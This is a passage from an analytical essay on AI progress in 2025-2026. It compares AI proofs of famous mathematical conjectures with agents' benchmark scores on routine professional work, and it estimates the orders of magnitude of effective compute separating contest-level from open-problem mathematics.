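| Experimental rigour | 9.02 | 7.00 |
| Claims match the evidence | 9.32 | 7.23 |
| Novelty | 7.05 | 7.45 |
| Significance | 7.04 | 7.34 |

The agents were behind on exactly the two scores that depend on taste, though only by 0.3 to 0.4 points. AI judges are poorly suited to measuring such a gap. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites evidence that AI reviewers focus on technical validity and give too little attention to novelty.

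The reply is that taste improves along with models' other abilities. Scripps AI Enablement's *AI Scientist (Sakana)* reports that the system wrote better papers when it ran on a more capable model. Similarly, Kirgis and colleagues first ran Opus 4.8 without extended reasoning, and those papers were so much worse that they did not send them to the experts. Critical judgement may have improved as well. In 2024 the best AI judge that Si and colleagues tried could tell good ideas from bad ones only 53 percent of the time. In 2026 an AI reviewer identified many of the flaws that experts considered fatal, though it gave them no more weight than minor ones. Both papers were bad, so this doesn't show that it would have recognised a good one.

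These observations refute the idea that taste stays fixed while other abilities grow, but they don't show that it grows as fast. To find out, researchers would have to give several generations of models the same unpublished questions, have the same experts grade the resulting papers without knowing which model wrote them, and compare the improvement with the models' progress on engineering. If experts still rejected the papers after engineering scores had stopped rising, taste would look like a separate ability that develops later. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models on more papers, which would be a start.

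A model might also be able to learn taste more directly than people do. Part of taste is predicting whether an experiment will work, and Si and colleagues and Chen and colleagues both propose training models to do this using the outcomes of past experiments. The agents' 936 studies include failed experiments and come with code and data. A large archive of such studies could provide training data for these predictions, as solved protein structures did for AlphaFold. It would help less with judging which results matter, because other researchers may need years to find that out, and reviewers, who could provide labels sooner, agree with each other only slightly more often than chance.

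## Routine expert work at the same dates

Experts rejected the two research papers that Claude Opus 4.8 wrote, but this suggests that research ability comes late only if the model could already do ordinary professional work well. The far-end view predicts that reliable routine work comes well before discovery, while the joint-arrival view predicts that they come together. Testing these predictions requires comparing each mathematical result with the routine work that models from the same months could do. Benchmarks of routine computer work give very different results. GPT-5.5, a model from spring 2026, scored 85 percent on one and 6 percent on another.

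### Short tasks and whole projects

Models do best on GDPval, which OpenAI built from the work of 44 occupations, including editors, compliance officers and real estate brokers. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned their own work into 1,320 tasks, which take an expert seven hours on average (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025, *GDPval*). For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared a model's work with a professional's without knowing which was which. Each comparison took more than an hour on average.

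The score is the share of comparisons in which the grader preferred the model's work or called a tie. Because ties count for the model, two equally good professionals would score slightly above 50 percent against each other. Claude Opus 4.1 led in 2025 with 47.6 percent. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reports 84.9 percent for GPT-5.5, so graders preferred the human's work in about one comparison in seven.

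GDPval is close to a best case for AI. The prompt contains everything the model needs, whereas an employee often has to find out what the boss wants. Scores fell when Patwardhan and colleagues supplied less context. GDPval also excludes work that requires talking to people, using a company's own software, or knowing things that nobody has written down.

Models do much worse on entire projects. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on 240 freelance projects that professionals had already completed, such as product designs, animations and data analyses. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. An agent gets the client's brief and files and must deliver the complete product. People then judge whether it is at least as good as the professional's version and whether a reasonable client would accept it. When the benchmark appeared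 in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of the projects.

Less than eight months later, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, GPT-5.5 succeeded on 6.3 percent of the freelance jobs, Claude Opus 4.8 on 8.3 percent and Claude Fable 5 on 15.8 percent. (The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives 16.1 percent for Fable 5.) Some of this increase may come from a better set-up, since the agents now have up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent that criticises each draft as a demanding client would.

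The Remote Labor Index is much harder than GDPval, and the kind of work is a likelier reason than the length of the projects, since success on the Index does not fall as projects get longer. Many of the projects involve 3D models, video or audio, and agents are still bad at operating the software for these and at judging the results. For one bathroom design, GPT-5.5 delivered a crude 3D model and an attractive picture that it had made with an image generator rather than rendered from the model. The Index may therefore understate how well AI does ordinary office work. But Brand and Burnham (2026) warn in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the tasks in both benchmarks are so self-contained that even high scores would not mean AI could do the jobs from start to finish.

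### Partial credit and finished work

*OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) contains 108 office workflows, which can involve several programs and change while the agent is working on them. They take a person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent has to file an expense claim by reading the company's guidelines, matching receipts with bank charges, finding an employee's details in an old report, and reacting to an email that arrives halfway through. The scoring program awards points for about 27 checkpoints per workflow, and counts a workflow as complete only if it gets full marks.

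In June 2026 Claude Opus 4.8 completed 20.6 percent of the workflows and earned 54.8 percent of the points. It averaged about 43 percent on the workflows it didn't complete, so the typical failure involved more than one forgotten step. The agents could click and write code well enough, but they lost track of constraints, missed messages, guessed when they should have asked, and did not check their work. No model in the comparison completed any workflow that takes a person more than 163 minutes.

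OpenAI reported a score of 72.6 percent for GPT-6 Astra in September, but this score includes partial credit and covers only the workflows that run without internet access. If Astra's unfinished workflows also averaged 43 percent, it completed about half of the set. If they averaged 60 percent, it completed about a third. Results from Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, which covers 122 professional workflows in 55 sub-industries, suggest that this range is realistic. Astra earned 73.1 percent of the points on that benchmark and passed 42.6 percent of the workflows. The leader, Gemini 4 Carbon, passed 45.9 percent.

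### Time horizons and reliability

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of the tasks a model can finish. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the tasks are mainly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR times skilled professionals on most of them. Each model attempts every task six times. METR then fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the time the task takes a human. The 50 percent horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 50 percent, and the 80 percent horizon is the length at which it is 80 percent.

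The difference between the two can be large. Suppose the odds of success halve each time task length doubles. A model with a 50 percent horizon of 16 hours then has an 80 percent horizon of four hours and a 99 percent horizon of about ten minutes. METR does not publish a 99 percent horizon because measuring it would require many more tasks, including very short ones.

GPT-5, from August 2025, had a 50 percent horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) raised the estimate by 55 percent, to about three and a half hours, after changes to the tasks and testing software. The model itself hadn't changed, so the estimate is only a rough guide. In May 2026, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a warning that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The chart therefore can't show how far routine programming advanced in the months when AI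 settled the most famous conjectures.

METR also warns against treating the horizons as a measure of whole jobs. The people it times are like new employees who don't know the project, and a program can score every task. Agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when METR judged the work as a whole instead of using automatic tests. This is direct evidence for the checkability view, though it may also mean that automatic tests miss faults a colleague would notice.

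### OpenAI's research intern

On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had built an automated research intern. *Research acceleration* (2026) uses the term for a system that works under people's direction and can complete clearly specified research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Much of the work is routine, such as writing code, fixing infrastructure and monitoring experiments. By mid-August, agents in OpenAI's research organisation were working 3.1 days for every day of human labour. Yet over six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that were four to eight hours long. High-level planning made up a tiny part of what the agents wrote.

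Two days later, OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof. The company's staff had steered the agents, so by the standard of the intern data the proof would also count as a success with human help, although the two announcements seem to describe very different levels of ability. The intern data run only to July, so they mostly describe earlier models. They also leave out tasks without a clear outcome, and an AI classifier judged whether the rest had succeeded. Researchers may have intervened in some cases because they changed their minds, not because the agent needed help.

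In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam interprets OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat, while OpenAI says that success rates generally rose between January and July. Even if OpenAI is right, its researchers still could not routinely give a model a day's work and get back a finished result, while its models were producing new theorems.

### Discovery and routine work by date

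Two more benchmarks provide results for some of these dates. *APEX-Agents* (2026), from the company Mercor, gives each agent one attempt at each task set by investment banking analysts, consultants and corporate lawyers. AutomationBench-AA simulates business processes such as sales and payroll in 40 made-up versions of common office programs. Artificial Analysis (2026), the company that runs it, measures the share of objectives that a model achieves without breaking a rule.

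| Date | Mathematical milestone | Measure of routine work | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | Olympiad gold | GDPval, wins or ties against experts | 48% (Claude Opus 4.1) |
| October 2025 | Forgotten solutions to ten Erdős problems found | Remote Labor Index, acceptable projects | 2.5% |
| January 2026 | New proof for Erdős problem 728 | APEX-Agents, tasks passed | 24% (Gemini 3 Flash) |
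| May 2026 | Unit distance conjecture disproved | GDPval, wins or ties against experts | 85% (GPT-5.5) |
| June 2026 | Five of ten First Proof lemmas, one prompt each | OSWorld 2.0, workflows completed | 21% (Claude Opus 4.8) |
| August 2026 | Ten results by an internal Astra | Remote Labor Index, acceptable projects | 16% (Claude Fable 5) |
| September 2026 | Navier–Stokes blowup with a force | AutomationBench-AA, objectives achieved | 69% (GPT-6 Astra) |
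| November 2026 | Riemann hypothesis | Agents' Last Exam, workflows passed | 46% (Gemini 4 Carbon) |

The last column mixes different tests, so it shows a trend only where the same test appears twice. (Snorkel AI's leaderboard is undated, but it lists models from autumn 2026.)

The far-end view predicted a period in which AI did routine work reliably but made no discoveries, and the table contains no such period. When AI produced its first new proofs of Erdős problems, the best agent failed at three quarters of the banking, consulting and legal tasks. When the proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared, the best agent still failed at more than half of the workflows in Agents' Last Exam. The best evidence for the far-end view is GDPval, on which models were already close to experts in 2025, a few months before the first new proofs. The view predicts this order, but its compute version also predicts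 a delay long enough for effective compute to grow by several orders of magnitude, and a few months is far too short for that.

GPT-5.5 took most of these tests and two mathematical ones, and its results show that routine work does not have a single level of difficulty.

| Test | GPT-5.5's score |
|---|---|
| GDPval, wins or ties | 84.9% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 35.4% |
| OSWorld 2.0, workflows completed | 13.0% |
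| Remote Labor Index | 6.3% |
| FrontierMath Erdős, one attempt at each conjecture | 0% |

Research-level mathematics with known answers falls in the middle of the routine tasks, and open problems come last. This is consistent with the joint-arrival view if both kinds of work are spread widely over the same range. The view's prediction that the two improve together also mostly holds. Between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's score on Tier 4 rose from 83.0 to 97.6 percent, and Artificial Analysis measured a clear gain on long office projects. On Artificial Analysis's version of GDPval, however, Astra did worse than Sol, by a margin equivalent to losing about 56 of every 100 comparisons. Astra took about half as many steps per task there, so it may have scored lower only because it did less work.

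Two results are hard to explain on the checkability view. Models do well on GDPval even though no program can reliably judge the deliverables, and agents finished few OSWorld workflows even though a program can judge most of each workflow. Defenders of the view can reply that developers have large collections of human judgements about documents to train on, but must build simulated offices before a model can practise in them. If so, scores should rise quickly once such simulations exist. Artificial Analysis reported a best score of 48.6 percent on AutomationBench-AA in July, and Astra reached 69 percent in September. This rise is consistent with the reply, but two months of results on one benchmark are weak evidence for it.

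### One success and success every time

The comparison between mathematics and office work is unfair in one respect, because a conjecture needs only one successful proof from many attempts, while a payroll department has to get the right answer every month. A system that settles a conjecture in 3 percent of its attempts has a 95 percent chance of settling it at least once in 100 independent tries. An employer would soon replace a payroll system that got only 97 percent of payslips right.

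Routine work is ahead of discovery when both are held to the same standard. Discovery seems to come first only if one success is enough for discovery but routine work has to be reliable. If one success is enough for both, routine work came first, since Claude Opus 4.1 equalled or beat professionals on nearly half of the GDPval comparisons before any AI proof of an open Erdős problem. Routine work is also more reliable. In a single attempt at each problem, GPT-6 Astra passed 42.6 percent of the workflows in Agents' Last Exam and settled 2.9 percent of the conjectures in FrontierMath Erdős. These success rates depend on how hard the chosen problems are, and Bloom picked the conjectures for their difficulty.

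Repeated attempts help less with routine work, partly because clients want every job done and partly because somebody has to recognise the good attempt. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge for the Remote Labor Index and adjusted it until it agreed with people about the overall success rate of older models. The judge then accepted 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.25 percent. Even if it accepted every good project, about two thirds of those it accepted were bad. A company that generated 100 versions of a project and let this judge choose would often send the client a bad one, whereas Lean would reject every faulty proof.

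According to METR, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. More attempts would help only with that last group.

### Models, budgets and missing information

Companies achieved most of the famous results with unreleased models, while outsiders usually test routine work on released ones. The table may therefore place a mathematical result beside a routine-work score from a model several months older. GPT-6 Astra allows a closer comparison, because an internal version produced the ten results of August and outsiders could test the released version in September. The released version failed at more than half of the workflows in Agents' Last Exam. Artificial Analysis found that it met every criterion in only 31 percent of its attempts on GDP.pdf, a test of reasoning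 about professional documents. The two versions may differ, but a delay in release can't explain such a large gap between the mathematical results and the routine work.

Budgets differ even more. The Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 $150 per project and the other models $50. OpenAI estimated that an effort like the Navier–Stokes proof would cost $15 million, which is 100,000 times the Fable 5 limit. This gap could explain why AI solved a Millennium problem but failed to produce a floor plan. However, it can't explain the August results, which cost about $200 each on average, counting only the successful searches.

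Extra computation also helped little on OSWorld 2.0. GPT-5.5 completed about 14 percent of the workflows whether it could take 150, 300 or 500 steps. Claude Opus 4.8 used about 50 percent more tokens than Opus 4.7 but completed only two percentage points more of the workflows. Opus 4.8 cost $72 per workflow, or about $45 for each hour of human work replaced. That is already roughly what many office workers earn, so few firms would pay for hundreds of attempts.

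Some failures come from poor tools or instructions rather than a lack of ability. In GDPval, black squares appeared in more than half of GPT-5's PDF files. They disappeared after Patwardhan and colleagues told the model to look at its documents before submitting them, and a set of such instructions raised its win rate by five percentage points. An employer can fix problems like these quickly, and they aren't evidence of how hard the work is.

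Missing information is harder to fix. The statement of a conjecture contains everything that makes a proof right or wrong, but an expense claim may depend on a fact in an old report that nobody has mentioned. OSWorld's agents were worst at finding and keeping track of such facts. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* lists the gap between clean and messy work among the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting human-level AI. If hidden facts are the main obstacle, mathematics may be easier for AI than office work because the question is complete, not because the answer is easy to check. Researchers could test this by rerunning the OSWorld workflows with every hidden fact in the instructions and the same scoring. If completion rates rose only slightly, missing information would not be the main cause of failure.

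## The effective compute between contest problems and open problems

Fourteen months passed between olympiad gold and the Navier–Stokes proof. Even in that short time, models could have crossed a large gap in difficulty if they were improving quickly. The compute version of the far-end view predicts a large increase in effective compute between the two results, so testing it requires estimating how many orders of magnitude effective compute grew in those months.

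### From months to orders of magnitude

Each year, effective compute grows by the growth in training compute times the gain from better algorithms. A logarithm turns that product into orders of magnitude per year:

distance = years × log₁₀(yearly growth in training compute × yearly gain from algorithms)

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026, estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. It gives no rate for algorithmic progress, but Epoch researchers have published estimates of threefold and sixfold a year. OpenAI announced its olympiad result on 19 July 2025 and its Navier–Stokes proof 1.14 years later, on 8 September 2026.

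- If algorithms improve 3 times a year, effective compute grows 15 times a year, or 1.18 orders of magnitude. Over 1.14 years that makes 1.3 orders, a factor of about 22.
- If they improve 6 times a year, effective compute grows 30 times a year, or 1.48 orders. The distance is then 1.7 orders, a factor of about 48.

Alpöge announced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November 2026, 1.34 years after AI reached olympiad gold. The same calculation gives a gap of 1.6 or 2.0 orders of magnitude in effective compute.

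The result depends heavily on which open problem is used as the endpoint. The first new AI proofs of Erdős problems came in January 2026, only half a year after gold, so the distance to them is 0.6 or 0.7 orders of magnitude. The 45 days between the quasi-Riemann result and the full proof add less than 0.2 orders. Yet in Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics* (2026), Keating calls the full proof "several orders of magnitude more shocking" than the quasi-Riemann result. Either his shock was a poor guide to how hard the proof was for AI, or something other than effective compute closed the distance, such as Alpöge's guidance or the methods that OpenAI had just published.

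### How fast algorithms improve

The estimate of 6 times a year comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, who put 179 models on a single scale of capability using their scores on 38 benchmarks. They assumed that capability C depends on training compute F as follows:

C = k × ln F + b

The slope k is the benefit of extra compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. The estimate of k comes from three families of Meta's LLaMA models, because models within a family differ in size but share a training recipe. The average slope was 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Compute would have had to grow by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year to have the same effect.

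A small change in the slope changes the estimated gain a lot. The gain is about 4 times a year using the slope of the LLaMA 2 family alone (0.20) and about 20 times a year using that of LLaMA 3.1 (0.12). Including statistical error, the estimates range from 1 to 50 times a year. Ho and colleagues distrust the LLaMA 3.1 figure but found no good reason to drop it.

Newer estimates of algorithmic progress are higher. In Epoch AI's February 2026 newsletter *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho guesses that the rate is 10-fold a year. His guess includes the later training phases that produce reasoning models, while the older estimate of 3-fold covers only pre-training, the first phase, in which a model learns to predict text. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives an expected rate of 20-fold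 a year.

| Yearly gain from algorithms | Range | Orders of magnitude to Navier–Stokes | To Riemann |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3×, pre-training only (2024) | 1.5–64× | 1.3 (1.0–2.9) | 1.6 (1.2–3.4) |
| 6×, Ho and colleagues (2025) | 1–50× | 1.7 (0.8–2.7) | 2.0 (0.9–3.2) |
| 10×, Ho's guess (2026) | 2–50× | 1.9 (1.1–2.7) | 2.3 (1.3–3.2) |
| 20×, MIRI, for catching up | 2–200× | 2.3 (1.1–3.4) | 2.7 (1.3–4.0) |

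MIRI's rate is probably too high for this purpose. It measures how quickly the compute needed to match an existing model falls. Developers can match a model with little compute by training a smaller one on its outputs, but they can't use that method to reach a level that no model has reached.

Multiplying the two growth factors also assumes that they are independent, and they may not be. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the Transformer, the design behind current language models, with an older design, the LSTM. According to Epoch AI, the Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Some of the apparently steady progress in algorithms may therefore come from a few old inventions whose benefits increase as training runs grow. If training runs stopped growing, those gains would stop too. But the paper's experiments went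 no higher than 10¹⁸ FLOP, far below the size of a modern training run, and Ho thinks that better data explains more of the recent progress.

### A check against measured capability

The distance can also be estimated from how much the models improved, without assuming how fast training runs grew. On the scale of Ho and colleagues, ten times the training compute raised a LLaMA model's capability by 0.168 × ln 10, or about 0.39 units. GPT-5 is 0.84 units above the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) explains that the same two models are 20 points apart on Epoch's public index, at 150 and 130. Since 0.84 units correspond to 20 points, ten times the effective compute corresponds to about nine points on the index.

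Epoch AI's *AI software progress* gives GPT-6 Astra a score of 166. The 16 points between GPT-5 and Astra correspond to about 1.7 orders of magnitude of effective compute, which matches the estimate from dates that assumes a sixfold gain per year. This agreement gives the figure some support, but less than two independent estimates would, because both calculations use the LLaMA slope. The slopes of the separate model families give between 1.5 and 2.4 orders of magnitude.

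A forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a non-profit that studies AI timelines, uses a different rate to convert model improvement into effective compute. It treats the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 as four orders of magnitude of effective compute, where the LLaMA slope gives 2.7. At the forecasting model's rate, the step from GPT-5 to Astra is about 2.6 orders of magnitude, which is almost ten times the effective compute that the LLaMA slope gives for the same improvement.

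### Which way the errors push

No company has published the training compute of a closed 2026 model, and both famous proofs came from internal versions. The largest training run known to Epoch AI is still Grok 4's, from July 2025, which used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The growth rate of 5 times a year is therefore an extrapolation for the whole period. Epoch's 90 percent interval for that rate, 4 to 6 times a year, changes the distance to Navier–Stokes by only about 0.1 orders of magnitude. But if training runs didn't grow at all between the two dates, the estimate is 0.8 orders of magnitude too high, and only 0.5 or 0.9 remain.

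GPT-5 is an example of such a break. It probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI focused on the later phases of training a smaller model, and Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to be larger again. If the olympiad model was also below the trend and the Navier–Stokes model was back on it, training compute grew faster than 5 times a year between the two, and the estimate is too low. A starting point three times below the trend would add about 0.5 orders of magnitude. Most of this correction may cancel out, though, because GPT-5 was more capable than GPT-4.5 despite the smaller run, so its algorithms and data were presumably ahead of the trend.

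Reinforcement learning on mathematics probably makes the estimate too low as well. If developers shifted training effort from other subjects to mathematics, some of the progress came from that shift, and a developer who had not made it would have needed more compute for the same proofs. Concentrating on one task can greatly reduce the compute needed, as with AlphaFold, which needed less than a thousandth of GPT-4's. Epoch AI found in April 2026 that progress had sped up on three of four measures, all concentrated in mathematics and programming, where a program can check answers. The exception was a set of machine-learning puzzles that allowed five attempts each and no outside tools, which Epoch AI thinks developers may not have trained for.

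The size of this effect is hard to judge. Astra scores 170 on Epoch's index for mathematics and 164 on its index for software engineering, a difference worth about 0.65 orders of magnitude. But these indices compare models with each other, so if every company shifted towards mathematics at the same time, the scores would not show it. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reported in May that Anthropic's models had long been weaker at mathematics than their general level suggested, although the gap had almost closed in recent versions. Six months later, an internal Claude helped prove the Riemann hypothesis. Unless Anthropic changed its training a great deal in those months, an unusual concentration on mathematics was not necessary.

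Correcting for test-time compute also increases the distance. The olympiad models had two sessions of four and a half hours, while about 10,000 agents worked on Navier–Stokes. If those agents replaced a larger training run, the distance at equal thinking time is greater than 1.7 orders of magnitude. Davidson's guess that longer thinking can replace one to three orders of training compute would raise it to between 2.7 and 4.7. This is the largest of the corrections, but it doesn't apply to every open problem. The successful searches behind OpenAI's ten results of August 2026 used far less test-time compute, and the results came 1.04 years after olympiad gold. For those problems the formula gives 1.2 or 1.5 orders.

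Both dates are uncertain. The olympiad takes place once a year, so a general model might have been good enough for gold months before July 2025. Half a year would add 0.6 or 0.7 orders of magnitude to the estimate. OpenAI gave its agents the Millennium problems in September 2026 because of a rumour, and a somewhat older model might have succeeded if anyone had spent millions of dollars on the attempt earlier. If so, the estimate is too high.

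More of these errors push the estimate up than down. Two orders of magnitude seems a reasonable central estimate for famous problems, and four is possible if the thousands of agents did much of what a larger model would have done alone. The figure would be below one order of magnitude only if training runs had stalled or algorithms had improved much more slowly than most of the estimates suggest.

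### Why this is not Davidson's gap

Davidson's best guess for the effective FLOP gap between AI that can do 20 percent of cognitive tasks and AI that can do all of them is four orders of magnitude. An estimate of two orders of magnitude of effective compute between contest problems and open problems would not show that his gap is too wide, because that estimate covers only a range within mathematics, while his covers the whole economy.

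The *Takeoff speeds report* weights tasks by pay, so mathematics hardly affects the size of the gap. Contest problems and open problems could both lie near the bottom of the economy's range, or both near the top, with the same distance between them.

Two orders of magnitude would be half of his gap. So the estimate rules out a difference of six or eight orders of magnitude between contest problems and the most famous open ones, but it doesn't show that the two are nearly equally hard.

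We can try to place the Navier–Stokes model on Davidson's scale by extrapolating from Grok 4's training compute. Growth of 5 times a year gives about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP by September 2026. Davidson measures compute in terms of 2020 algorithms, so this figure must be multiplied by the gain from about six years of algorithmic progress.

| Yearly gain from algorithms | Effective FLOP in September 2026, in 2020 terms |
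|---|---|
| 3× | 2 × 10³⁰ |
| 6× | 1 × 10³² |
| 10× | 3 × 10³³ |

In Davidson's original scenario, AI can do 20 percent of tasks at 10³². If algorithmic efficiency grew 3- or 6-fold a year, the Navier–Stokes proof came before or at about that level, which would be very early for a discovery. But the later revision of his model requires only about 10³² for full automation. By that measure, the same system should have been within two orders of magnitude of doing all cognitive work, and with 10-fold annual growth it should already have been able to do so. It clearly could not, since the best agents still failed at more than half of professional workflows. Either algorithms didn't improve that fast for six years, or the revised requirement is too low. The thresholds and growth rate are uncertain by far more than the distance between contest and open problems, so this comparison can't establish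 where discovery falls on the path to full automation.

Routine work is a better starting point for comparison for the far-end view. Claude Opus 4.1 equalled or beat professionals in nearly half of the GDPval comparisons at about the time of olympiad gold, so the same one to two orders of magnitude of effective compute separate that level of routine work from the Navier–Stokes proof. The gap between reliable office work and the proof cannot yet be measured, because AI had not achieved reliable office work by November 2026.

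### Research taste as a separate quantity

Forecasters who model the automation of AI research have to decide whether choosing good experiments needs more effective compute than writing the code for them. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) has a milestone for the full automation of coding, called Automated Coder, and later ones that end with superintelligence. Research taste has its own part in the model, which works roughly like this:

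1. The forecasters extrapolate METR's time horizons to estimate the effective compute needed for an Automated Coder.
2. They assign that system a level of research taste, measured in standard deviations above the median human researcher.
3. Each further order of magnitude of effective compute raises taste by a fixed number of standard deviations. An exponential function then converts taste into a multiplier on research output.
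4. AI replaces the researchers whose taste is worse than its own. The average taste of the whole organisation, multiplied by the number of experiments it can run, determines how fast algorithms improve.

The gap between coding and research ability is therefore not a single fixed number. It follows from the starting level and the rate of improvement:

gap = (required taste − taste of the Automated Coder) ÷ improvement per order of magnitude

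Suppose, for illustration, that the Automated Coder has the taste of a median researcher and that the goal is three standard deviations higher, about the best of 740 people. If taste improves by 1.5 standard deviations per order of magnitude of effective compute, the gap is two orders of magnitude, but at 0.5 it is six. The model can represent either the joint-arrival view or the far-end view, depending on the size of the taste gap and the rate of improvement, both of which are very hard to measure. Averaging taste across an organisation may also understate the importance of a few leading researchers, whose choices direct everyone else's work.

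METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses a single curve to relate effective compute to the share of AI research and development that AI can do, with no separate quantity for taste. METR concludes that the AI Futures Project's results are fairly robust to such simplifications. This is only weak evidence that taste makes little difference, because both models rely on similar trends in effective compute. METR's two main uncertainties are how to measure algorithmic progress and how effective compute relates to the automation of real tasks, and resolving a famous conjecture doesn't reduce either of them.

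The gap of one or two orders of magnitude in effective compute between contest problems and open problems mostly measures progress at solving problems that someone else selected. People provided much of the taste behind both famous proofs, so we can't use the gap to estimate how fast taste improves with effective compute.
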